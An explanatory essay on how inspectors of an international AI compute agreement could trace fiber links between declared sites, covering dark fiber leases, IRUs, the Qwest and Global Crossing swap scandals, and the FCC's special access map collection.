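# Commercial fiber route databases and the transparency of dark fiber leases

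## Fiber routes, strands and rights to use them

Commercial fiber route databases map the fiber-optic cables that run between and within cities. Companies compile them and sell access, usually labeling each route with the carrier's name and a few other details. Dark fiber leases are contracts to use the glass fibers inside those cables without the equipment that sends light through them, and outsiders rarely see these contracts. Telecom companies use both the databases and the leases every day. Inspectors could also use them under an international agreement that limits the computing power of AI facilities.

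Suppose such an agreement sets a per-site cap (a limit on the computing power at one facility) and each party reports its facilities to inspectors as declared sites. The cap is meant to limit how large a model anyone can train, but an owner can train one model across two sites that each stay under the cap if enough fiber connects them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) and could use 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. An inspector who checked each data center against a cap of, say, 10,000 chips would find that all 20 complied.

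Distance and cost offer limited protection against training runs spread across many sites. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a training run over 23 sites on a 4,800 km network and estimates that the network would cost under 1% as much as building the data centers. That result depends on fiber reserved for the purpose. Among the groups Epoch AI examined that train over the ordinary internet, the largest models had used about a thousandth of the computing power used for frontier models such as Grok 4. The inspector therefore wants to know what fiber joins two declared sites and why it is there.

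The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this problem by applying its monitoring rules to clusters of chips instead of buildings. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the links between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if their owner has networked them to work together. Two sites linked in this way would count as one cluster at any distance. This closes the loophole on paper, but someone still has to find the link before the definition can be applied.

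### What lies in the ground

A link between two sites starts with a lateral, the short cable that joins a building to a main route. Cables within one urban area are called metro fiber, and cables between cities are called long-haul fiber. A link between AI sites in different regions will often use both. Long-haul routes mostly follow roads, railways and pipelines.

Along much of a route, the cable runs inside a conduit, a buried pipe that can hold several cables, often with different owners. For example, Zayo, a large fiber carrier, recently used a federal grant to build a 193-mile route in California. Its *Middle Mile Grant Program Bi-Annual Performance Report* (2026) describes plastic conduit at a design depth of three feet, two new amplifier huts, and 432 strands.

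A strand is one glass fiber. Traffic normally needs two strands, one for each direction, which together are called a fiber pair. The number of strands in a cable varies widely. Corning, a large manufacturer, offers one of its cable families in ordinary versions with 288 and 432 strands and in "extreme density" versions with 1,728 and 3,456. The current product page, Corning's *RocketRibbon Cable*, lists up to 6,912 strands, which is 576 ribbons at 12 fibers per ribbon.

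"High-count" is a loose term for cables with hundreds or thousands of strands, and the number the industry considers high has risen. According to the Fiber Optic Association, a professional society, high counts began at 432 and doubled to 864 before 1,728-strand designs arrived. Corning sells high-count cables for ducts, direct burial and poles, and advertises up to twice as much fiber per duct as before. A carrier with room in its conduit can therefore add thousands of strands to an existing route without digging a new trench or changing the route's line on a map.

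Light weakens as it travels, so a long route also needs amplifier sites. Meta (2025), which is redesigning the buildings at these sites, puts the usual spacing at 50 to 60 miles. A typical site today is a small, apparently windowless building with equipment racks, cooling, batteries and a diesel generator, behind a chain-link fence. If one site fails, the entire intercity route fails. ISE Magazine's *New 500-Mile Dark Fiber Route to Link Data Centers* reports eight amplifier sites between St. Louis and Tulsa, which makes nine spans of about 56 miles, within the range Meta gives.

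Amplifier sites are useful to an inspector because they stand above ground at predictable intervals, while nearly everything else is out of sight. They don't help with a link between two sites 30 miles apart, because a link that short may not need an amplifier.

### Route miles and fiber miles

Carriers measure their networks in route miles and fiber miles, which are easy to confuse. A route mile is one mile of ground along which a cable runs, however many strands it contains. A fiber mile is one mile of a single strand. A mile of 144-strand cable is one route mile and 144 fiber miles.

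Dividing the second by the first gives the average number of strands along a route. Zayo reports 133,000 route miles and 15 million fiber miles:

15,000,000 ÷ 133,000 ≈ 113 strands

The annual report (*Form 10-K*) for 2025 from Uniti Group, another American carrier, gives about 240,000 route miles and 11.2 million fiber miles, or an average of about 47 strands per route. The difference is probably due to the kind of network. Uniti runs local telephone and broadband service in some 1,400 markets, many of them small, and those routes need fewer strands than a line between large data centers.

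Neither average is a good guide to any particular place. Zayo's California route is 193 miles long and has 432 strands, nearly four times the company's average, which makes 193 × 432 = 83,376 fiber miles. Even people who fill in official forms confuse route miles with fiber miles. The grant report gives 193 on its line for "new fiber miles", which, read literally, would mean that the cable contains a single strand.

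Adding carriers' route totals together can also count the same route twice. Uniti's total includes routes it leases as well as routes it owns, so a leased route appears in both companies' totals if its owner counts it too.

### Four ways to obtain a link

A company that wants fiber between two sites can build it, take an indefeasible right of use (IRU), lease dark fiber, or buy lit capacity. Dark fiber means strands supplied without transmission equipment, which the customer adds. The carrier runs the equipment on lit fiber and sells capacity.

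| Way to obtain the link | Who owns the cable | Who runs the equipment | How long the right lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build | The user | The user | As long as the user keeps the cable and the permission to cross the land |
| IRU | The carrier | The user for dark strands, the carrier for lit capacity | A fixed term, commonly 20 years or so |
| Dark fiber lease | The carrier | The user | A fixed term, usually up to 5 years for schools |
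| Lit capacity | The carrier | The carrier | As long as the service contract runs |

Building a new route leaves the most records. For the California route, Zayo needed an environmental assessment, construction permits, and rights of way across tribal land, private land, and land managed by the state transportation department and the federal Bureau of Land Management. A builder can skip some of these steps by buying space in someone else's conduit. The carrier Lightpath plans to sell conduit, dark fiber and lit wavelengths on a route of about 392 miles between Columbus and Chicago, according to the trade publication Converge Digest.

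An IRU is the closest a customer can get to owning part of another company's cable. The SEC (2008), the US securities regulator, defined it in a court filing as "an irrevocable right to use a specific amount of dark fiber or lit capacity". The right runs for a specified period and is usually exclusive. The holder can treat the strands as its own for most of the cable's useful life, but the carrier still owns the cable, and most maps would show it under the carrier's name.

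A dark fiber lease gives the customer use of strands, as an indefeasible right of use (IRU) does, but for a shorter time. USAC administers the federal program that subsidizes internet service for American schools and libraries. Its *Eligible Fiber Services* says that the customer leases a specific number of strands on a provider's network and pays separately for the equipment that lights them. USAC lists IRUs under the same heading, so the difference between the two is partly contract length. EducationSuperHighway, a nonprofit that advises school districts, says that traditional leases usually run for up to five years, with monthly payments. Schools are small customers, so their terms may differ from those a cloud company signs. Uniti Group offers dark fiber under multi-year leases and IRUs, and says that its largest cloud customers have driven the construction of "extremely high-count fiber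 systems".

A customer that buys lit capacity pays a recurring fee and holds no strands, while the carrier owns and manages everything between the two ends. Uniti sells lit capacity as optical waves, each a separate color of light on a shared strand, at 10 to 400 Gbit/s. One 400 Gbit/s wave is 16 times the threshold in the draft treaty, so two sites could count as one cluster under its rules without any dark fiber between them. Dark fiber or a new cable is more likely for training the very largest models, because Epoch AI's example needs about 120 fiber pairs on each link.

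### Why carriers swap strands

Carriers also get fiber through swaps, which involve little cash. Two carriers grant each other rights to strands or capacity, typically as a pair of IRUs.

It makes sense for a carrier to install far more strands than it needs today, because digging the trench costs much more than the fiber. Epoch AI assumes about $53,000 per kilometer to install fiber underground, and only about $6,700 per kilometer for 120 pairs and their casing. Real projects can cost more. Zayo reports about $161,000 per mile ($100,000 per kilometer) in California for construction, labor and materials together.

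That leaves carriers with spare strands only on the routes they built. If one has a surplus between Denver and Dallas and another has a surplus between Dallas and Atlanta, they can swap strands so that each reaches a new city without digging. A carrier may also swap to get a second path between two cities it already serves, so that an excavator cutting one cable doesn't disconnect its customers. Swaps have a bad reputation because some carriers used them around 2000 to inflate their revenue, which is why the SEC defined the term in a fraud complaint.

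Swaps make it harder for an inspector to trace who uses a cable's strands, because the user may no longer be the cable's owner. A strand in one carrier's cable may belong for twenty years to a second carrier, which leases it to a cloud company. Some contracts have also let the buyer exchange its strands for different ones later, which the SEC calls porting. A record of who held which strands could therefore be accurate at signing but wrong two years later.

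### The inspector's four questions

Under a per-site cap, the important feature is a high-count path, which is a continuous route between two places on which one user holds many strands. High-count cables between towns are fairly common, but an 864-strand cable with forty customers may not give any of them a high-count path. A single customer can also assemble such a path from pieces of several carriers' cables. The question "What fiber joins these sites?" therefore combines four separate questions.

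1. **Does a physical path exist?** The cables have to connect, and passing close to each other is not enough. Two lines that meet on a map may stand for cables that nobody has spliced together. A real path can also be a patchwork. Zayo's California segment belongs to a 622-mile route from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, and the grant report lists 193 miles as new and 429 as leased.

2. **How many strands serve the two sites?** The strand count of a cable is only an upper limit, because other customers use the same cable. The thinnest piece of the path sets the real maximum. If a 144-strand lateral is a site's only connection, then at most 144 strands reach the building, even if the main route outside holds 3,456.

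3. **Who holds the right to them?** This may be the cable's owner, the holder of an IRU, a tenant of that holder, or the other party to a swap. The answer sits in contracts.

4. **What does the holder use them for?** According to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*, large training clusters and distributed inference (running finished models for users from several sites) are both driving demand for long-haul dark fiber. The same strands can carry either. The carrier may not know which it is, since on dark fiber the customer runs the equipment.

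A path is "unexplained" if the declared work of the two sites does not account for it. Suppose an owner declares that each of two sites answers queries from its own region and sends the other a nightly backup. One fiber pair between them would be explained, because on Epoch AI's assumptions about equipment a pair carries 51.2 terabits per second, which is plenty for backups. Two hundred strands held by the same owner would be unexplained. If the owner had declared a joint training run, the strands would be explained, and the inspector would next add the two sites' chips together and compare the total with what the agreement allows.

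The amount of fiber therefore matters as much as whether it exists, and so does the detail of the declaration, because a vague one ("AI workloads") would account for almost any amount. An unexplained path also doesn't prove cheating. Extra strands cost so little once the trench is open that a company might well take 200 when it needs 10, and leave the other 190 dark for years.

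## The fiber boom and its capacity swaps, 1998 to 2005

In the late 1990s carriers built more fiber than they could fill. Some then traded the surplus with each other and counted the trades as revenue. Regulators and Congress investigated and published e-mails, prices and sworn testimony about deals that normally stay private. The two best-documented cases are Qwest, a Denver company with a network across the United States, and Global Crossing, which sold capacity on undersea and land cables around the world.

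### How IRUs became a product

When carriers planned these networks, demand seemed unlimited. Patrick Joggerst, Global Crossing's former president of carrier sales, called it "insatiable" in testimony to Congress (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest*, 2002). He said that the company's success attracted competitors that had their own financial backers and wanted to match its reach. Each builder also had good reason to install many spare strands while the trench was open. Building this way made sense for one carrier but produced a glut when several did it. By August 2000, a Global Crossing sales executive was writing to colleagues that prices were "dropping fast".

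Qwest started in the early 1990s as a construction company that planned to build a fiber network between major American cities and then sell itself. Joseph Nacchio, who became chief executive in January 1997, decided to run the network as a telecom business instead. According to the SEC, Qwest intended to keep 48 strands in each cable for its own services and sell the rest as IRUs, the long-term rights described in the previous section.

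At first, Global Crossing sold only IRUs. Qwest's customers in 1999 included the long-distance carrier MCI WorldCom, the local telephone company Ameritech, the power company Entergy, and Global Crossing. The SEC attached a list of these sales to its complaint, giving the quarter and buyer for each sale but not the route.

An IRU sale brings in revenue only once, so the carrier must make another sale the next quarter to match it. Investors therefore valued monthly service fees more highly. The SEC alleges that Qwest mixed its one-time sales of IRUs and equipment into the revenue it reported from services. These sales made up more than $900 million of its $3.9 billion revenue in 1999 and almost 30% of its revenue in the first half of 2000. As the glut grew, carriers became reluctant to buy from Qwest unless Qwest bought from them at the same time. Qwest began making these swaps in 1999, and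 they became larger and more frequent over the next two years.

### The Enron swap, step by step

One of the last swaps was with Enron, an energy company that also owned fiber. The account below comes mostly from allegations in the SEC's March 2005 *Complaint* against seven former Qwest officers and employees.

1. Enron granted Qwest an IRU in a large amount of dark fiber, for which Qwest agreed to pay $308 million.
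2. Qwest granted Enron an IRU in lit capacity on Qwest's network.
3. Both companies signed on October 1, 2001, but the contracts carried the date September 30, the last day of the third quarter.
4. Qwest booked $85.5 million of revenue from its side of the deal in the third quarter.

The $308 million is a price and the $85.5 million is revenue, so the difference between them isn't necessarily the net cash Qwest paid. In other swaps, the amounts were almost equal, with Qwest spending about $289 million on East Asian cable capacity in the first half of 2001 and booking about $288 million from the sellers. The SEC alleges that Qwest had no need for at least two-thirds of that capacity.

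Qwest had little use for Enron's fiber either, according to the same complaint. The fiber duplicated routes that Qwest already owned in areas of low demand. An internal analysis before the deal found that most of it had only "scrap value" and that Qwest was overpaying by $36 million to $75 million. The finance manager who negotiated the deal allegedly gave Qwest's accountants a different analysis, in which the price matched the market. The claims about the fiber's value deserve less weight because the SEC dropped them from its amended complaint of 2008, though it kept the false date and the $85.5 million.

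Qwest's accounting made such deals attractive. Suppose two carriers each sell the other a 20-year IRU for $100 million, so the payments cancel out. If both spread their revenue and costs evenly over the 20 years, each records $5 million of revenue and $5 million of cost a year, and the swap adds nothing to profit. Qwest instead booked its revenue at once and treated its purchase as a long-lived asset, spreading the cost over many years. In this example, it would record $100 million of revenue and $1.25 million of cost in the first quarter, raising that quarter's profit by almost $99 million.

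American accounting rules allowed a seller to book an IRU's full price at once only under strict conditions. The seller had to identify the specific fiber or capacity, which then had to stay fixed, and ownership had to pass to the buyer. A swap had to meet two more conditions: the two assets had to be dissimilar, and the seller needed good evidence of what each was worth. The SEC alleges that Qwest had no reasonable basis for calling the assets dissimilar and kept no record of how it valued them. In the view of the SEC (2004), Qwest should have spread the revenue over the life of each contract or recorded none. Timothy Lucas, who headed a task force at the body that sets these rules, compared swapping similar capacity to trading a blue truck for a red one, which shouldn't add to anyone's revenue. (Newer rules for leases have since replaced some of this accounting.)

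The SEC puts Qwest's improper revenue from swaps at $312 million in 1999, $506 million in 2000 and $674 million in 2001, a total of about $1.5 billion. Its 2005 estimate of about $3 billion covers all IRU sales, and its $3.8 billion total covers the whole alleged fraud, including equipment sales and other business.

### Promises outside the contract

Many buyers wanted the right to port, or exchange, their capacity later, either because the route they wanted didn't exist yet or because they didn't yet know where their own customers would need service. In June 2001, for example, a Qwest manager proposed that FLAG Telecom, an undersea cable company, buy 10 units of capacity on one Pacific cable and exchange them for 16 units on another a few months later, once the second cable had opened.

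A right to port meant the asset was no longer fixed, so Qwest couldn't book the revenue at once. The SEC alleges that Qwest executives got around this by promising porting privately without telling their own accountants or the outside auditor. Its first complaint lists seven such deals, on which Qwest booked more than $366 million. The SEC also alleges that Qwest put false dates on contracts it hadn't finished by the end of a quarter. The table gives some of the larger examples.

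| Buyer | Quarter | Revenue booked at once | What Qwest allegedly concealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verio | Q3 1999 | $57 million | A spoken promise that Verio could exchange its capacity |
| Cable & Wireless | Q4 2000 | $108 million | A written side agreement and an e-mail promising an exchange |
| Cable & Wireless | Q1 2001 | $69.8 million | Signature on April 12 of a contract dated March 31 |
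| FLAG | Q2 2001 | $19.9 million | A spoken promise of an exchange |
| Global Crossing | Q2 2001 | Nearly $97 million | A spoken promise of an exchange at the original price |
| Enron | Q3 2001 | $85.5 million | Signature on October 1 of a contract dated September 30 |

Global Crossing's written contract with Qwest allowed porting only if both companies consented at the time. Jackie Armstrong, a lawyer for Global Crossing, testified under oath that Qwest's negotiator, Susan Chase, had orally promised that Qwest would consent. Robin Wright, who handled the business side of the deal for Global Crossing, supported Armstrong's account. Chase, sitting on the same panel, denied making any such promise but said she had no reason to expect a refusal.

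Armstrong told the committee that she would have been very surprised if Global Crossing had signed without the promise, even though she had warned the company that it would probably lose if it had to enforce the promise in court. In a later e-mail to Qwest, she complained that Qwest had activated whatever capacity it could by the end of the quarter rather than the capacity Global Crossing needed. The signed contract therefore showed which routes Global Crossing held that day, but not which routes it expected to end up with.

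According to the SEC, porting was common across the industry. In late 1999, for example, Qwest sold $140 million of IRUs to the carrier ICG and committed to buy back $104 million of them so that ICG could take other capacity instead.

Sellers could also move capacity on their own initiative through grooming, which means shifting lit capacity they have already sold, either to use the network more efficiently or because the network has changed. Grooming broke the same accounting rule as porting. A carrier can groom lit capacity because it runs the equipment and can reroute the customer's traffic. The SEC's 2008 definition of grooming covers only lit capacity, while its definition of porting also covers dark fiber. A record of who holds which dark strands should therefore stay accurate for longer than a record of lit capacity, unless someone has promised an exchange.

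The false dates matter less for tracing fiber because the alleged gaps were short, 12 days for Cable & Wireless and one day for Enron. They mattered to Qwest because of the quarterly deadline. In the Cable & Wireless case, two executives called Qwest's president at home on April 1 to tell him that nobody had signed.

### Global Crossing and Roy Olofson

Global Crossing spread its IRU revenue over the life of each contract in its formal accounts, but it also published its own "cash revenue" figure, which included almost the full value of what it sold in swaps. The chairman of the House subcommittee said swaps contributed $720 million to this figure in the first half of 2001. Arthur Andersen audited both Global Crossing and Qwest and accepted a different treatment of very similar deals at each company.

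Roy Olofson, a vice president of finance at Global Crossing, returned from medical leave in May 2001 and listened to a recording of the company's latest call with analysts, in which the chief executive said there had been no swaps in the quarter. Colleagues had told Olofson about several, including one with another carrier, 360networks. Global Crossing was due to pay $200 million and receive $150 million, but according to Olofson only the $50 million difference changed hands. Global Crossing still reported the $150 million as cash revenue. 360networks went bankrupt within months, and Global Crossing never got the capacity it had bought.

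Olofson also obtained an internal list of deals for the second quarter. In about 13 of the 18 largest IRU transactions, the two sides exchanged equal or nearly equal amounts of cash. He sent a letter to the company's chief ethics officer on August 6, 2001. Global Crossing later announced that it had fully investigated his concerns and found no merit in them, but Olofson testified that nobody had interviewed him or given his letter to Andersen. Light Reading's *Qwest Called on Global Crossing* reports that Andersen said it learned of the letter only months later. The company dismissed Olofson at the end of 2001 and filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002.

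Olofson told the committee that when he wrote the letter, he had seen what Global Crossing was selling but had no idea what it was buying, and that he was asking for an investigation. Some colleagues closer to the network were blunter. One network planner wrote in March 2001 that his team couldn't justify buying $15 million of capacity from Qwest, and that the sales staff now wanted $60 million.

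Another employee at the company complained in an e-mail that the sales staff didn't know exactly what they were getting. Peter Deutsch, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said that at one point Global Crossing couldn't tell whether Qwest was offering it something it already owned. If he was right, the company might have unintentionally given an inaccurate list of its fiber to an inspector who asked for one.

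### Allegations, settlements and admissions

Executives from both companies testified that such swaps were legitimate and that their companies always accounted for them properly, according to Government Executive's *Global Crossing had 'inside track' on Defense contract, CEO says* (2002). EE World's *lawmakers grill global qwest worldcom brass* reports that they also said swaps and capacity sales were a small part of revenue. Nacchio told analysts that certain swaps had brought Qwest $540 million in the first half of 2001, only about 5% of the company's revenue. But Qwest had been promoting its growth to investors, and an internal document attributed over a third of that growth to IRUs.

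Qwest's position weakened in September 2002, when it announced that it would restate about $950 million of swap revenue because its policies and practices didn't support the earlier accounting. Because Qwest made this correction itself, it's the nearest thing to an admission in the case. Qwest made further corrections, and by October 2004 it had cut its past revenue by $2.5 billion, according to The Washington Times (2004).

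That month Qwest settled with the SEC, agreeing to pay a $250 million penalty and to keep a permanent compliance officer who would report to outside directors. Qwest neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the settlement didn't establish that anyone had committed fraud.

The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 19136* (2005) announced charges against Nacchio and eight other former officers and employees. Two of the nine settled immediately, also without admitting or denying the charges. In a separate criminal case in 2007, a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading for his sales of Qwest stock. The published record is therefore good evidence that Qwest's accounting was wrong. The evidence for the secret promises consists of documents and of sworn testimony that other witnesses disputed.

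### What the auditors could see

Andersen, Qwest's auditor, had far better access to the company's records than any outsider and noticed that Qwest depended on IRUs. The SEC alleges that Andersen approved a draft of the 1999 annual report that disclosed this dependence, and that Qwest's chief financial officer had the passage removed just before filing without telling Andersen. In June 2001 Andersen told Qwest that it could no longer be associated with the company's accounts unless Qwest disclosed more.

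Andersen apparently didn't know about the promises to port. It could see the contract, the price and the route, but the promises were made by e-mail or phone. When Qwest's finance chief found the Cable & Wireless side agreement in October 2001, she told the auditor and the board's audit committee. They agreed that the $109 million deal was too small a share of Qwest's revenue to require a correction. An inspector would need a different threshold, because a path with many fibers between two AI sites could matter a great deal under a per-site cap and still make up a trivial part of a large carrier's revenue.

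Most of what the public knows about these promises came from people with legal power or inside knowledge. Olofson's letter raised the alarm about Global Crossing. The SEC then subpoenaed documents from Qwest in February 2002 (Olavsrud, 2002, *SEC's Global Crossing Probe Spreads to Qwest*). Qwest refused to give even Congress its internal review of the FLAG deal, according to CRN's *Investigators Say Global Crossing, Qwest Withholding Information*.

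An inspector with similar powers should probably ask for engineering records as well as contracts. A salesperson can promise a different route over the phone, but someone has to connect the capacity before the buyer can use it, and that work is likely to leave a record.

The comparison with AI sites has limits, however. Qwest wanted to exaggerate its business and had no evident interest in hiding where its cables ran. Its executives allegedly concealed the porting promises to protect a revenue figure, which made routes uncertain as a side effect. Many of the disputed deals also involved lit capacity, some of it under the Pacific, rather than the dark fiber on land that would most likely connect two large training sites.

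Carriers also swap capacity for ordinary business reasons. Even the subcommittee's chairman said when he opened the hearings that carriers can use such purchases to relieve bottlenecks and meet customer demand. An inspector who treated every swap as suspicious would spend most of the time investigating legitimate deals.

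## Secret maps and compulsory maps, 2001 to 2017

In the early 2000s, a patient researcher could learn a good deal about American fiber routes from public websites. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some officials and companies considered this information dangerous and wanted it hidden. In 2012 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, ordered carriers to submit maps of their routes, which it then kept from nearly everyone else.

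### Sean Gorman's dissertation

Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, mapped every business and industrial sector in the American economy and the fiber network that connects them. His professor called the work "tedious and unimportant", but after September 2001 companies wanted to seize it and government officials wanted to suppress it, as Blumenfeld reported in *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (2003) on the front page of The Washington Post.

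Two examples from the story, also in Neowin's *US Security Compromised by Grad Student?*, help explain the alarm. Gorman could click on a bank in Manhattan and see whose lines ran into it and where. He could also select a cable trench between Kansas and Colorado and work out how someone with a hedge clipper could cause the most havoc there. The bank example is close to the task of an inspector, who also starts from a building and wants to know whose cables reach it.

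Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said Gorman should turn in the dissertation and get his grade, and then he and his professor should burn it. Clarke called the fiber network "our country's nervous system", according to beSpacific's *Dissertation Raises Post 9/11 Security Concerns*. Yet Gorman had found all his information on public websites, as Fox News reported in *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*, and none of it was classified.

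In August 2003 George Mason University (2003) announced that an Internet Infrastructure Study was extending Gorman's work with money from the university's Critical Infrastructure Protection Project. The university presented the study as an example of cooperation between government, companies and academics. Gorman received his doctorate in 2004. In the university's *On the Map*, he recalls a strong feeling after the attacks that "obscuring, hiding, or classifying data" could provide security.

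### Arguments about secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that a compiled map can be dangerous even if every fact on it is harmless alone. An attacker learns little from one carrier's route along a railway, but may learn from a map of ten carriers' routes that all ten run through the same trench. The trenches run for thousands of miles, which is too far for anyone to guard.

The main argument against secrecy in Gorman's case is that his sources were public. Anyone else could have repeated the work even if the dissertation had been burned, and researchers later rebuilt much of the long-haul map from public records. Secrecy also hides weak points from people who could fix them. A bank may buy service from two carriers in case one cable breaks, but it can't check whether both cables share a trench if neither carrier will show it a map.

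Both arguments are mostly about where cables run. An inspector also needs to know how many strands serve two sites and who holds them. That information is less useful than the route to someone who wants to cut a cable, although a high strand count can mark a cable as a valuable target.

Congress had already passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which exempts data from public-records requests if a company voluntarily gives it to the Department of Homeland Security and asks for protection. Officials who knowingly disclose the data can go to prison. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. These protections were meant to make companies more willing to report weaknesses. The law covers only voluntary submissions, so an agency that compels companies to provide maps needs other rules to keep the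 maps confidential.

### Why the FCC ordered route maps

The FCC wanted maps to study competition in special access, the market for dedicated lines between fixed points, such as a cell tower and the switching center that handles its calls. Large local telephone companies such as AT&T and Verizon sold these lines under price caps set by the FCC. In 1999 the FCC adopted rules for relaxing the caps where it expected competition. It suspended those rules in August 2012 because of evidence that they weren't working as predicted, and in December it ordered a large data collection to help it write better ones.

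The FCC's *Report and Order* (2013) explains why the FCC needed maps. Competition for dedicated lines can differ from one building to the next, and a competitor with fiber in a street can probably serve the buildings along it. The FCC therefore wanted to know which streets each competitor's fiber followed.

Carriers objected to the cost. One cable company estimated that mapping a single large city would cost $4 million and mapping all its areas at least $50 million. Two cable associations proposed that companies send whatever maps they had, or just a list of the places they served. The FCC refused, because its own staff would have had to combine these into a uniform map. It did accept a scale of 1:24,000, which is detailed enough to identify the street but not the cable's position within it.

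The objections also show that carriers' own records were uneven. Cox, a large cable company, kept maps of both its main routes and its laterals, the last stretches to customers. An association of rural carriers told the FCC that its members generally had maps of their main routes but not of their laterals. An inspector who asked carriers for maps of their laterals could therefore find that some had none.

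The FCC initially estimated that about 6,400 companies would have to respond. Its order covered dedicated-line providers of every size, including electric utilities and local governments, and buyers that spent at least $5 million a year on such lines. It applied only in areas where the local telephone company was under price caps, which left out the territories of many small rural companies. The FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Special Access Data Collection* (2014) warned of fines of up to $160,000 per violation or per day, with a maximum of $1,575,000 for a continuing violation.

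Most of the answers covered 2013, but the maps had to be accurate on the day of filing. Companies with more than 1,500 employees had to file by January 29, 2015, and smaller ones by February 27.

### What the maps had to show

The map question, number II.A.5, applied only to "competitive providers". The FCC's questionnaire, *Mandatory Data Collection* (2014), defines these as rival telephone companies, long-distance carriers, cable companies, and anyone else under the FCC's authority who provided dedicated lines or had connections that could carry them. The definition excludes an incumbent (the established local telephone company) inside its own territory. AT&T therefore had to map the fiber it used to compete in another incumbent's territory, but not the fiber in its own. The FCC assumed that incumbents had lines of some kind to every building in their territories, which is probably why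 it didn't ask them for maps.

The FCC's *Instructions for Data Collection for Special Access Proceeding* (2014) required each competitive provider to map the fiber "spans" that it owned or held under an IRU. A span is a length of fiber with equipment at both ends. The map had to include laterals as well as main routes, although cable companies could omit laterals in their franchise areas. Providers could also omit long-haul connections between their service territories, such as a link from Los Angeles to New York. The maps were therefore much more useful for finding links within a city than between regions.

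Each line on a map came with four pieces of information:

- the provider's name
- its trade name
- its FCC registration number
- a record number

The FCC didn't ask for strand counts, which would have added little to a study of competition because a carrier with fiber in a street can easily add more services to it. It also didn't ask for each line's cable size or construction date, or whether the provider owned the fiber or held an IRU.

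Providers did have to report the points where their networks connected with other companies' networks, and the year each point opened. This information would help an inspector check whether two companies' cables connect. The coordinates had to be accurate to 0.0005 degrees, or about 55 meters north to south.

In response to a separate question, each provider listed the buildings it reached, with the address, the bandwidth it sold there, and whether any of its connections used fiber. If it reached a building through an IRU, it also named the company that supplied most of the capacity, or wrote "unknown" if it couldn't find out. This was the closest the FCC came to recording who held rights in whose cable. But the FCC counted all of a provider's paths into a building as a single connection, so a building with two strands could look the same in the data as one with 200.

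### IRUs, shorter leases and unlit strands

To decide who would map which fiber, the FCC defined an indefeasible right of use (IRU) as a lease of at least ten years that gives the holder "the right to access and exclusively use specified strands of fiber" or a set amount of bandwidth. The holder also takes on most of the risks and rewards of ownership, and typically pays at least 25% of the price up front. The ten years ran from the date of the agreement, so an IRU with one year left still counted.

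The FCC's definition is narrower than the SEC's in the Qwest case, which sets no minimum term. Sprint worried that the FCC's draft would include ordinary service contracts that the parties had labeled as IRUs, while AT&T worried that it would exclude genuine IRUs with shorter terms or smaller upfront payments. The FCC acknowledged that such IRUs might exist but kept the ten-year minimum because it wanted to count holders who were effectively owners.

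As a result, shorter dark fiber leases barely appeared in the data. A company using dark fiber under a shorter lease answered only the first two questions and filed no map, unless it also owned lines, held them under an IRU, or leased "unbundled" local lines, which incumbents had to rent to competitors under separate FCC rules. The table shows how the FCC treated different kinds of fiber.

| Kind of fiber | On the route map? | In the list of buildings? |
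| --- | --- | --- |
| Owned by a competitive provider and in use | Yes | Yes |
| Owned and unlit, reaching a building | Unclear, because a span needs equipment at both ends | Yes, with a bandwidth of zero |
| Held under an IRU of ten years or more | Yes, on the holder's map | Yes, with the main supplier's name |
| Held under a shorter dark fiber lease | Not on the customer's map | Not on the customer's list |
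| Long-haul, between service territories | Optional | Not applicable |
| An incumbent's own fiber in its home territory | No map required | Yes, if it carried dedicated service |

Suppose a carrier owns an 864-strand cable between two data centers in the same city. It leases 200 strands to an AI company for five years and grants another carrier a 15-year IRU in 12 strands. The two carriers each draw one line on their maps, but the AI company draws nothing if it has no other qualifying lines. The complete FCC file would then show both carriers on the route but not the customer with 200 strands.

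Longer deals could also be missing from the building lists. A company that had granted an IRU in its fiber to a building didn't report that connection unless it had kept other strands there, presumably because the FCC expected the IRU holder to report it. If the holder was outside the FCC's authority, neither company would list the connection. The cable's owner would still draw the route, but the map wouldn't identify the holder.

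The FCC collected detailed bills for dedicated services but told companies not to report revenue from selling dark fiber.

### Who could see the data

In October 2014 the FCC adopted a protective order, a set of confidentiality rules for the data collection. The most sensitive data, including the maps, went into a secure computer system run by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Only outside lawyers and consultants who had no part in a client's competitive decisions could use it. They could work remotely but couldn't save, e-mail, download or print anything. NORC kept a record of everything they opened.

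A consultant who wanted to take an analysis out of the system had to ask NORC, which checked that the analysis didn't contain the underlying data. The same non-disclosure rules still applied to the analysis after it left the system. The order also allowed reviewers to use the data only for the FCC's special access proceeding, so a consultant who noticed a suspicious path between two data centers could not have reported it to an arms control inspector.

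Fifty people had applied for access by July 2015. The FCC received eight objections, one from a consulting firm on behalf of 126 clients. Service Electric, a cable company, argued that releasing its routes would expose it to "possible sabotage". The FCC's *Order and Modified Data Collection Protective Order* (2015) rejected nearly all the objections, partly because they came too late and partly because the FCC thought its safeguards were adequate.

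The same order nevertheless tightened the rules for maps. Other federal agencies had raised concerns about critical infrastructure, so the FCC decided to show reviewers only a list of the providers with fiber in each census block (a small area the US Census Bureau uses for counting people), or a building's distance from the nearest fiber, and not the routes themselves. The FCC also hid exact bandwidths above 1 Gbit/s. Reviewers therefore couldn't tell a 10 Gbit/s office connection from a 400 Gbit/s link, although only the faster one would exceed the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s threshold.

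AT&T asked the FCC to let the parties see their rivals' detailed maps, but only under the existing confidentiality rules. According to Fierce Network, it wanted to answer competitors' claims that their fiber was too far from most buildings to serve them. AT&T argued that the census-block data already showed competitors almost everywhere customers wanted dedicated lines, and that the maps would confirm this.

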